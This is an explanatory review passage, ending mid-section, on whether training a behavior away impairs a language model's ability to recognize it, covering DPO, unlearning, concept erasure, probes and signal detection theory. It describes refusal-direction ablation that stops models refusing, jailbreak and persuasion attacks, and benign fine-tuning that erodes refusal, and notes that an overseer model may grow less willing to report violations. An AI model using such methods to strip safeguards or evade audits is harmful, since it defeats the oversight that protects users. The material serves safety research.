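# Does training away a behavior impair a model's ability to recognize and discuss it?

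## What training a behavior away can mean, and which abilities it might cost

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large sample of human writing. It picks up the ugly parts of that writing too, so developers train it further to keep it from producing things like insults, instructions for making a weapon, or claims to be conscious. Suppose a company trains a model never to write insults, then uses it to moderate a forum, where it reads each post and answers whether the post insults someone. Before the training, the model flagged nine in ten insults. Now it flags about seven in ten. The training may have damaged the model's ability to tell insults from harmless posts, or the model may still tell them apart as well as before but answer "yes" less readily.

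Training a model not to write insults could plausibly weaken its ability to recognize them, or leave that ability intact. Writing and recognizing insults both draw on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a change meant to affect one ability can also affect the other. But people who never swear usually know the swear words, and a model might likewise need only a small change near its output to stay polite.

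### Four abilities

The forum model has at least four abilities that the training might affect. It can produce an insult, and it can recognize one in someone else's writing. It can also explain one, which includes saying why a remark is worse than teasing, translating it, or quoting it in a note to a human moderator. Finally, it can report on itself, for instance when a user asks whether its last reply was insulting or whether it tends to turn rude when provoked.

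Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at another. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German group-chat messages and were then asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Under all five wordings of the prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Conversely, a small toxicity classifier can label abusive comments but cannot write a sentence.

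Explaining an insult, unlike recognizing one, is hard to do without repeating some of it. A model that avoids insulting words in every context will therefore explain insults badly, even if it has lost no knowledge of them. Self-reports can be unreliable for a different reason. Developers often train models directly on how to describe themselves, and a model may repeat such a description whether or not it matches what the model does.

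### Four ways of training a behavior away

The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might collect messages that provoke rudeness, pair each with a civil reply, and adjust the weights until civil replies become likely. In preference training, the developer supplies two replies to each message, one civil and one insulting, and raises the probability of the civil one relative to the other. The usual form is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers call this safety training when the aim is to stop harmful output. These methods all target what the model writes, and none requires a change in what it can distinguish.

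In concept erasure, an engineer looks for where the model's internal states mark a text as insulting, then edits the model or those states until a classifier can no longer detect that mark. When the erasure is complete, some loss of the model's ability to recognize insults is close to being the goal.

Unlearning also changes the weights of a finished model, but it targets knowledge. The engineer picks a forget set, here a collection of insults and writing about them, and a retain set of everything the model should keep. The engineer then makes the model worse on the forget set while holding its performance on the retain set steady. The algorithms for doing this differ a good deal in what they disturb.

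Before any of this, the developer can filter the training data by deleting insults, then train a model from scratch so that it is never trained on them. This is the most thorough approach in principle, but it is expensive to revise because any change means training the model again.

### Suppression and removal

Whether these methods suppress a behavior or remove the knowledge behind it matters more for a moderator than how they work. Suppression stops the model from producing the behavior but leaves the knowledge in place. After removal, no prompt can draw the knowledge out, though further training may bring some of it back. Removal is better for preventing misuse, because suppressed knowledge can resurface, but suppression is better for a moderator, because a model that has lost all knowledge of insults has little basis for recognizing them.

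Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw a different distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They use "removal" for taking away the effect of particular training data on a model, and "suppression" for keeping content out of its outputs. They warn that removal does not guarantee suppression. Even if a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the resulting model may still generate something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalize. Similarly, a model trained without insults could probably work out what an insult is if it had read about anger, contempt and what wounds people's vanity.

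Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases in which the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They argue that much of what is called unlearning instead lowers the probability of certain outputs, scrambles internal states, overwrites facts or teaches the model to refuse. They also object that many benchmarks count knowledge as forgotten when the model fails to output it, so a model that declines every question on the topic can score very well. Paraphrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the supposedly forgotten content back, which makes this suppression by the definitions above.

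Suppression seems to be the usual result. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by locating the internal features specific to a forgotten class and boosting them while the classifier ran. With most of the methods, the classifier recovered much of what it had supposedly lost. Image classifiers differ greatly from chatbots, but Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that, in language models, methods that rely on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave most of the mechanisms behind it in place.

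A model can also lose an ability less obviously, through training aimed at something else. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network that reports which attributes are present in an input and is trained to stop reporting one of them, B, while still reporting the others. The network can do this by changing only its output stage, which may leave a usable score for B inside the network. But training on the other attributes can also weaken the internal trace of B, even when none of the training targets B's own output. Applying this to the forum model is a large step, but if it holds there, the model's knowledge of insults could weaken while the developer was improving something else.

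### Looking inside the model

To find out whether knowledge has survived, researchers look at a model's internal states, and four terms come up constantly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of several dozen layers. For each word or part of a word, the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, slightly simplified, as

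h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output,

where h is the list, attention carries information over from other words in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Since layers only ever add, something that an early layer writes can stay available to later ones.

A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. If insulting posts tend to lie further along some line than friendly posts, that line may be an insult direction.

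The best-known example concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through chat models, averaged the internal states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r. They then deleted it. If r has length 1 and x is an internal state, the edited state is

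x' = x − (r · x) r,

which takes out the part of x that lies along r and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. This is ablation: deleting one part of the internal state to see what depended on it. What depended on it was refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions once the direction was gone, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For the present question the important thing is what happened next, namely that the models answered. Safety training had left the knowledge in place and put a refusal in front of it, which is suppression in nearly pure form.

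The single direction is probably a simplification. Barez, Wu and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be all of how a model represents it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that also steer refusal.

A linear probe reads a model's internal states without changing them. The researcher collects these states for texts already labeled as insulting or not, then trains a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers and applies a cut-off. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the information is present in the model in an easily readable form. Ablation can test whether the model uses that information, which a probe can't show. A good probe score can also overstate what the model represents. In Laubrock's main experiments, probes distinguished human from AI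 texts well, but so did classifiers that used only word frequencies. The probes may have been picking up ordinary vocabulary more than any concept of authorship.

There is fairly direct evidence that models represent recognizing a harmful request separately from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along either one makes it refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two would have different effects. According to their summary on the forum LessWrong, they added a question to each harmless request, asking roughly whether it could cause harm, to which the model normally answered "No". Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at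 "No".

A reader of the summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer, so the second direction may not represent refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues largely agreed, saying that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make the model produce the words of a refusal, and that it may be fairly shallow. If anything, this supports the optimistic reading of the forum case, because a separate judgment of harmfulness has a good chance of surviving safety training if that training mostly works on a shallow layer of refusal wording.

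### Why a fall in flagging is ambiguous

Psychologists faced the forum problem long before language models existed. In perception experiments, people needed a stronger stimulus to report seeing a swear word than to report a neutral one. One theory held that the mind protects itself from offensive words. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that people may instead wait until they are sure, because mistakenly reporting a swear word is embarrassing. We cannot tell from the thresholds alone which explanation is correct.

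Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that every post gives the detector some amount of evidence for "insult", more on average for real insults than for other posts but with overlap, and that the detector says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Two rates then describe its performance. The hit rate is the share of insults that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. From these come two measures:

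d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, and zero means that the detector cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the detector is unbiased and positive when it is biased toward answering no.

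Suppose the forum model starts with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and training lowers the hit rate to 69%. Interpreting that drop requires the false alarm rate after training, which the company may not have thought to measure.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After, if false alarms fall | 69% | 2% | 2.55 | 0.78 |
| After, if false alarms rise | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |

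If false alarms have fallen to 2%, sensitivity (d') is unchanged to within rounding. The model separates insults from other posts as well as before but needs more evidence before it flags one. If false alarms have risen to 31%, d' has dropped from 2.56 to about 1.0, and the model's ability to recognize insults, as shown in its answers, is damaged. On a forum with 100 insults among 1,000 posts, both models would correctly flag 69 insults, but the cautious model would flag 87 posts in total and the damaged model 348.

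The two models also need different remedies. Lowering the cautious model's threshold could in principle restore its original 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate. The company might do this by rewording the instruction or by acting on weaker signs of a "yes". No threshold would restore the damaged model's performance. At its former 10% false-alarm rate, it would catch only about 39% of insults. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these two cases, because the cautious model's accuracy on a balanced test set also falls, from 90% to 83.5%, even though it has lost no ability to recognize insults.

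Refusals can make a model seem less sensitive than it is. Suppose the trained model declines to comment on some of the insulting posts, and the tester scores each refusal as "not flagged". Hits drop to 69% while false alarms stay at 10%, so d' falls to about 1.8. But a model that refuses mainly on the insulting posts is still distinguishing them from the others, so the tester needs to count refusals separately.

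The formulas also assume that both piles of evidence follow a normal curve and have the same spread. Where this fails, d' shifts along with the criterion, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that a single pair of rates is not enough to detect the failure. Testers can detect it with graded answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a variant of d' for unequal spreads, along with the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no assumption about the shape of the piles. The AUC is the chance that a random insult gets a higher score than a random harmless post, so guessing gives 0.5. Testers can easily get such scores from open models by recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of only which is higher.

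In Laubrock's pilot study, all four commercial models labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, but their confidence ratings point to different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so much of its low hit rate came from a reluctance to say "AI". GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.20 and 0.34, well below chance, which means that it mistook signs of human writing for signs of AI writing.

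Training can move the criterion without changing sensitivity, at least when that is the goal. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open models on whether a situation calls for action, such as whether using a humidifier in a very dry room is wise. They then pushed the internal states of four models toward or away from acting, and trained each model to imitate its own altered copy. This moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion. None of this was safety training, so the results show that the harmless outcome in the table is possible, but not how common it is.

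A model's answers can become less sensitive while its internal states retain the relevant information. Laubrock compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had turned into assistants, and found that d' for authorship judgments fell by 0.34 on average. Probes on the models' internal states still separated the texts well, so the information was present but poorly reflected in the answers. Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether negated statements were true, correcting answers that several base models had been getting wrong. The study examined general assistant training rather than training aimed at a single behavior, but it means that "recognition" has to be checked in both a model's answers and its internal states.

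This matters to anyone who uses a model to grade, moderate or audit, because the model doing the checking has often had safety training against the things it is meant to find. Barez, Fu and colleagues worry that a model stripped of detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to notice similar ones in new settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the two measures to language models that oversee recommendations, where a hit is rejecting a flawed recommendation and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. An overseer with a shifted criterion and an overseer with lost sensitivity can let through the same number of flawed recommendations. If an auditor sees fewer violations after a model update, it could therefore mean that behavior has improved, that the detector has become worse at recognizing violations, or that it has become less willing to report them. The auditor can test the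 detector with little effort by running the same mix of known violations and known clean cases before and after the update and recording the hit and false-alarm rates each time.

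## Fine-tuning changes the output: what stays inside the model

Most research on what fine-tuning leaves behind covers toxic writing, which developers remove on purpose, and refusal of harmful requests, which often weakens by accident when someone adapts a finished chat model to a new job. The studies compare a model's internal states before and after training. Far fewer test the trained model on classification, which the forum company needs its model to do.

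### What the DPO loss measures

Each training example in DPO has a prompt w, a preferred continuation y⁺ (for the forum model, the civil reply) and a rejected one y⁻ (the insult). Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

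L = −E[ log σ( β log P − β log N ) ]

P = π(y⁺ | w) / π₀(y⁺ | w)

N = π(y⁻ | w) / π₀(y⁻ | w)

π(y | w) is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation y after prompt w, and π₀(y | w) is the same probability from a frozen copy of the original model. P is therefore the preferred continuation's current probability divided by its original one, and N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the constant β sets how much a given change in the ratios counts, and E is the average over all pairs.

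Before the first training step, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the civil reply and cuts the probability of the insult to a quarter of its old value. With β at 0.5, the expression inside σ is half the logarithm of 8, or about 1.04, and the loss falls to about 0.30. The loss would fall by the same amount if the probability of the civil reply stayed the same and the probability of the insult fell to an eighth of its old value.

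The loss doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish insults from compliments, and a model that produces fewer insults but as many compliments as before must be distinguishing them somehow. Once the gap between P and N is wide, widening it further barely lowers the loss, so that pair has little effect on the weights. The weights can therefore nearly stop changing long before training has altered whatever produces the insults.

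### Toxicity in GPT-2, before and after

Lee and colleagues studied this process in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. They first trained a linear probe on about half a million online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the residual stream at the last layer, averaged over all the words of a comment. It correctly classified 94% of comments outside its training set. They treated the direction given by the probe's weights as the model's overall toxicity direction.

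Next they looked for the parts of the network that write along that direction. The MLP in each layer of GPT-2 medium adds up 4,096 small contributions:

MLP(x) = g(x · k₁) v₁ + g(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each k is a key vector, a pattern to match against the residual stream x. The function g converts the match into a multiplier, and the MLP adds the value vector v, scaled by that multiplier, to the stream. The model has about 98,000 value vectors across its 24 layers, and Lee and colleagues kept the 128 whose directions were closest to the probe's. They then checked which words each vector makes more likely. Several promoted swear words, one promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and another promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

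To confirm that these vectors matter, they gave the model 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and used an automated detector to score the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting just one of the toxic vectors from the last layer lowered it to 0.305.

The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs. For each pair, GPT-2 continued a sentence from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once with the probe used to push it toward toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. By then toxicity had dropped to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3.

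Fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. For every parameter, including the toxic keys and values, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But the prompts now triggered the toxic keys and values less strongly. Small changes across many earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, so it matched the toxic keys less closely.

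Most neurons in an MLP are inactive on any given text, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron still multiplies its value vector by a small negative number. Training had moved most of the value vectors in the layers just before a toxic one slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. The negative multiplier reverses these small changes, so together they push the stream away from the toxic keys. No single weight has to change much, which may be why the rest of the model's behavior changed so little.

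After the words "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO, the most likely word was "work", but the swear word was still third. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic vectors easier to trigger, average toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. DPO had therefore suppressed the toxic output, which fits what Arditi and colleagues later saw with refusal.

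The small size of the weight changes doesn't establish that recognition survived too. These changes were enough to halve the model's toxicity, so they could in principle also have disturbed its recognition of toxic text. The shift in internal states is more reassuring, because if training moves the states of all texts by about the same amount, the distances between toxic and harmless texts stay as they were. But in their main experiments Lee and colleagues measured only toxicity, perplexity and how closely the model's continuations matched real Wikipedia text. They did not test whether the tuned model, or a probe on its internal states, could still pick out toxic comments, although they had half a million labeled comments available.

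### Safety training can sharpen a distinction

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that training a model to decline unsafe requests can push its internal states for safe and unsafe requests further apart, rather than shifting them all uniformly.

Jain and colleagues worked mostly with an artificial language in which every instruction combines a task with something to perform it on. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle is fine, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb isn't. They first trained a small transformer to follow instructions in this language, then trained it to answer unsafe combinations with a single empty token, which stood for "I can't help with that". For the second step, they compared imitation of good answers, DPO and a simple form of unlearning.

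To see whether the model separated the two kinds of instruction internally, they computed the average internal state for each kind and then, for each instruction x,

τ(x) = distance from x to the unsafe average − distance from x to the safe average

which is positive when x lies nearer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and the more effective methods produced wider gaps. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B gave similar results when Jain and colleagues compared the pretrained models with their chat versions on a set of 500 English instructions.

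They also examined how safety training changed the weights. The change had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, and its output lay in directions that the old weights hardly used. When they made the change larger than training had, the model trained with the weakest of the three methods became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards) and did no worse on safe instructions.

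This is mostly good for moderation, since a model that has learned to decline insults may represent them more distinctly than before. But as safety training went on, the model's internal states for unsafe inputs spread out along one dominant direction, which came to account for about 62% of their variation, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Jain and colleagues did not test how this affects moderation, but such a model could be very good at noticing that a post is bad and worse at identifying how bad it is, or in what way, because its states for different bad posts have become more alike.

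In the artificial language, the most effective kind of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO, and the model's internal states on successful jailbreaks looked much like its states on safe instructions. The model may have failed to recognize these jailbreaks as unsafe, but a measurement at the instruction's last token cannot distinguish recognizing an unsafe instruction from preparing to decline it. In this setup the answer immediately follows the instruction, so the model also computes the first word of its reply at that token.

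### Training against the representation itself

Because DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, two studies from 2026 train against the model's internal representation of toxicity. This is much more likely than DPO to impair the model's ability to recognize toxicity.

The method of Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, goes by the name REPO. It uses the same pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations as Lee and colleagues, and it adds a second, very small network called a discriminator. At every token, the discriminator looks at the language model's internal state in the final layer and guesses whether it came from a toxic continuation. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, and the language model trains to make it guess wrongly, by minimizing

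α × (drift from the original model on non-toxic text) − (1 − α) × (the discriminator's error)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. If the discriminator ends up at chance, then as far as it can detect, the final layer no longer distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. Since the model computes its next word from that layer, it should have little left with which to continue in a toxic vein.

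DPO and REPO reduce toxicity by similar amounts on ordinary tests. GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 for toxicity before training, 0.224 after DPO and 0.206 after REPO. (Lee and colleagues reported 0.453 for the model before training on the same collection of prompts, so it is safer to compare figures only within a study.) REPO held up better against deliberate attacks and comes much closer to removal than DPO does. Prompts optimized to bring the toxicity back raised the DPO model's score to 0.660, well above the original, but the REPO model's only to 0.208. Further fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the DPO model's score to 0.357 and the REPO model's to 0.294.

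A REPO model would probably be worse at recognizing toxicity, at least from its final layer, because that is very nearly the training objective. Sepahvand and colleagues did not test this. They did show that Gemma-2B, a somewhat larger model, scored as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but MMLU has little to do with toxicity. The discriminator's failure also doesn't prove that the information is gone. It had just 16 hidden units, and a new probe trained on the edited model might find what it missed. The edits were also concentrated in the deeper layers, so earlier layers may still carry a usable signal.

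Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, came to toxicity from the unlearning of dangerous facts. When they reused an objective designed for facts, toxic output fell by only 2–3%. Probes suggested why. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions at different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means that the direction turns considerably as a text passes through the network. An edit aimed at one direction in one layer leaves most of this untouched. They therefore trained a separate probe at each of nine layers and minimized

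the sum over layers of (internal state · toxicity direction at that layer)²

This is zero only when the state has no component along any of the nine directions. Toxic output fell by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. What models lose when they unlearn facts may therefore be a poor predictor of what they lose when they unlearn insults.

Of the methods so far, this one threatens recognition most directly, because it trains the model's internal state not to register as toxic when the model reads a toxic sentence. The training did not fully succeed, since the quantity above exceeded 80, far from zero, in some late layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Atil and colleagues then measured the toxicity of the models' own writing and their MMLU scores. Like the other two detoxification studies, theirs does not test whether the trained model can still classify toxic text written by someone else,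 so none of the three answers the forum company's question.

### When the lost behavior is refusal

Work on refusal gets closer to an answer because researchers checked whether models that had stopped declining harmful requests still recognized those requests as harmful.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by recording the model's internal state at two points in its input. Chat software wraps a user's request in a template, whose last few tokens mark where the assistant's turn begins. They recorded the state at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request at both points, but it computes the first word of its answer only at the second.

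The model's mistakes are informative because in those cases refusal doesn't match harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests grouped with other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests grouped with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests grouped instead by whether the model was about to answer or refuse them.

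This makes it possible to build a detector from a misbehaving model. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the model's internal state at the end of the request. They tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, and it classified 75% of them correctly. Llama Guard 3, a separate model built for this task, classified 17.8% correctly. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, so its high hit rate does not come from flagging everything.

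They then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. Another of their findings may help explain why refusal is much more fragile than this signal. The harmfulness directions differed from one category of risk to another, while the refusal directions were more alike across categories. If many kinds of harm share one mechanism for refusal, training that weakens it for one kind will weaken it for the others too. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and proposes fine-tuning that ties them together so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

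### 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied a more ordinary situation on a much larger scale. Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own harmless data and find that it refuses less. For example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to rob a bank, but it began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After the same amount of training on math word problems instead, it still declined.

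Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They ran everything three times and, for two of the models, added runs that updated every weight instead of a small set of extra ones, for a total of 138 fine-tuned models. Two other language models judged whether each answer to a harmful request complied with it, and agreed in 98% of cases. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 models. The most compliant model complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

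For each original model, they trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at the same two places that Zhao and colleagues had used. Then they froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A new probe for each version would have shown only that the information was still in there somewhere. A frozen one tests whether the original model's own way of marking harm still works. They summarized the result as

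retention = d' in the fine-tuned model / d' in the original model

with d' computed from the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests. A retention of 1 means that nothing has changed.

| | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
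| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well in every fine-tuned model as in the original, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the scores for harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while the scores for harmless requests did not change.

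The AUC at the end of the template never fell below 0.981, so recognition stayed strong despite a retention of 0.38. The two groups had started so far apart that they overlapped very little even after the gap became much smaller. The old threshold missed many harmful requests because their scores had moved below it, but a new, lower threshold would catch nearly all of them. In signal detection terms, this resembles the cautious moderator far more than the damaged one.

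Models with a larger rise in harmful compliance tended to have lower retention at the end of the template. The rank correlation across all 138 models was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The same pattern appeared among the requests put to a single model. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the requests that models complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the ones they complied with were still at 0.95. These requests were not borderline to begin with, since the original model's scores poorly predicted which requests models would comply with after fine-tuning.

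The internal change also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention at the end of the template had already dropped to 0.50 after 200 training examples, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the internal change causing the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues do not claim that it does, and the change may only accompany the loss. Retention also cannot serve as an absolute measure of compliance, because some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept refusing with a retention below 0.5, while Qwen3-32B lost part of its refusal with a retention of 0.57 or more.

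Some of the change at the end of the template is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, so it alters the model's states at the point where an answer begins. To measure this effect, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for an unrelated property, whether a request was long or short. Its retention at the end of the template was 0.72 where refusal had held and 0.58 where it had weakened. The harmfulness probe did better than this where refusal held and considerably worse where it weakened, so general disturbance explains only part of the result. New probes trained on each fine-tuned model's own states raised retention from 0.38 to 0.67, which shows that part of the apparent loss was a rearrangement of the information.

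The near-perfect scores at the end of the request may overstate how well the probes recognize harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came largely from different collections and a probe can rely on differences in style between them. On requests from new collections, the probes were weaker even in the original models, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. Retention at the end of the request also fell, to 0.84 where refusal had weakened and 0.94 where it had held. Losing refusal was therefore associated with a small loss in the recognition signal on unfamiliar requests, with the AUC falling by at most 0.07.

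Using such a probe as a monitor would also require choosing a new threshold. In the original models, when applied to readings at the end of the request, the old threshold flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from the new collections, along with 1–6% of the harmless look-alikes. At the end of the template, it flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of the look-alikes. These later readings seem to track the model's tendency to refuse, including when a request only sounds dangerous.

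### How much a probe can show

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, as Frank (2026) shows in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank studied political censorship in nine open models, eight of them from Chinese laboratories, and trained probes to separate 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes reached 100% accuracy in every model, at every layer Frank examined. But in Qwen3-8B, probes also separated food from technology and geography from music with 100% accuracy. When Frank randomly shuffled the labels on the political questions, probes in that model still reached 100% in all but the earliest layers.

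Each internal state in Qwen3-8B is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary can split 48 points in such a space in almost any way. A probe's accuracy on its own training examples therefore gives no information about the model.

Lee et al. and Cao et al. both scored their probes on fresh examples, so this part of the objection does not apply to them. Frank recommends a stricter test, in which a probe trains on five political topics and then classifies questions about a sixth. At each model's best layer, probes did this with 93.8–100% accuracy, while in a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. The models seem to represent political sensitivity as something broader than a list of topics. The closest equivalent for harmfulness is Cao et al.'s test on new collections of requests, where probes scored 0.83 to 0.96. That range is a better estimate than 0.9987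 of how well a chat model's internal states indicate harm.

The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss. Food and technology are different subjects, and a large language model probably represents most differences of subject that its training text contains. A brief fine-tuning run was unlikely to erase one of them. Cao and colleagues cite work that detected harmfulness in the representations of pretrained models before any safety training. If the signal comes from pretraining, we should expect it to survive, and its survival shows little about whether the model judges a request as harmful in any richer sense. However, Cao and colleagues also tested pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Retention at the end of the request was still 0.96 where refusal had weakened, so the signal doesn't depend only on alarming vocabulary.

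A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it. In the original models, the probe for request length reached an AUC of about 0.9 at the end of the template, but this doesn't show that chat models refuse requests for being long. Likewise, when a fine-tuned model complies with a request that its internal states still mark as harmful, that information evidently doesn't influence the output enough to prevent the answer.

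Frank describes the gap in three stages: a model detects a concept, routes it to a policy, and generates text accordingly. Yi-1.5-9B, which Frank left out of the main results because of data problems, illustrates detection without routing. Probes could detect political sensitivity in its internal states, yet it never refused a political question in English and rarely did in Chinese. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those Frank asked in Chinese, so the language of the question affected whether it used knowledge it plainly had.

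Routing doesn't have to end in a refusal, so an audit that counts only refusals can miss censorship. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 political questions in Chinese. Its successor, Qwen3.5-4B, refused none, but an AI judge gave its answers the highest possible score for repeating the Communist Party's line.

Frank also tested what depends on the political direction by deleting it (ablation). In three models combined, this changed little. The number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and no answer described the wrong event. The damage was severe in Qwen3-8B, where 39% of answers across several ablation strengths described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave a wrong date. In that model, the direction apparently carried knowledge of the events as well as the signal to censor them, so deleting it to remove the censorship also removed the facts.

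The best evidence that a model uses its harmfulness signal still comes from Zhao and colleagues, who reversed ordinary chat models' judgments of harm by shifting their activations along the harmfulness direction. Cao and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on models that had lost their refusals, nor did they ask those models whether a request was harmful. A model that said yes and then complied would still recognize harm in a way a moderator could use. If it said no while the probe still classified the request as harmful, the knowledge would remain inside the model, but a moderator could not get it by asking.

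## Erasing a concept from a model's internal states

After fine-tuning, a probe can usually still detect a concept in a model's internal states. Concept erasure aims to prevent this. Engineers developed it largely for fairness. If a hiring program's internal states contain no information about an applicant's gender, the program can't use gender in its decisions. Complete erasure would leave the forum model unable to flag insults, but erasure is rarely complete, and the best-understood methods only prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

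### Nullspace projection

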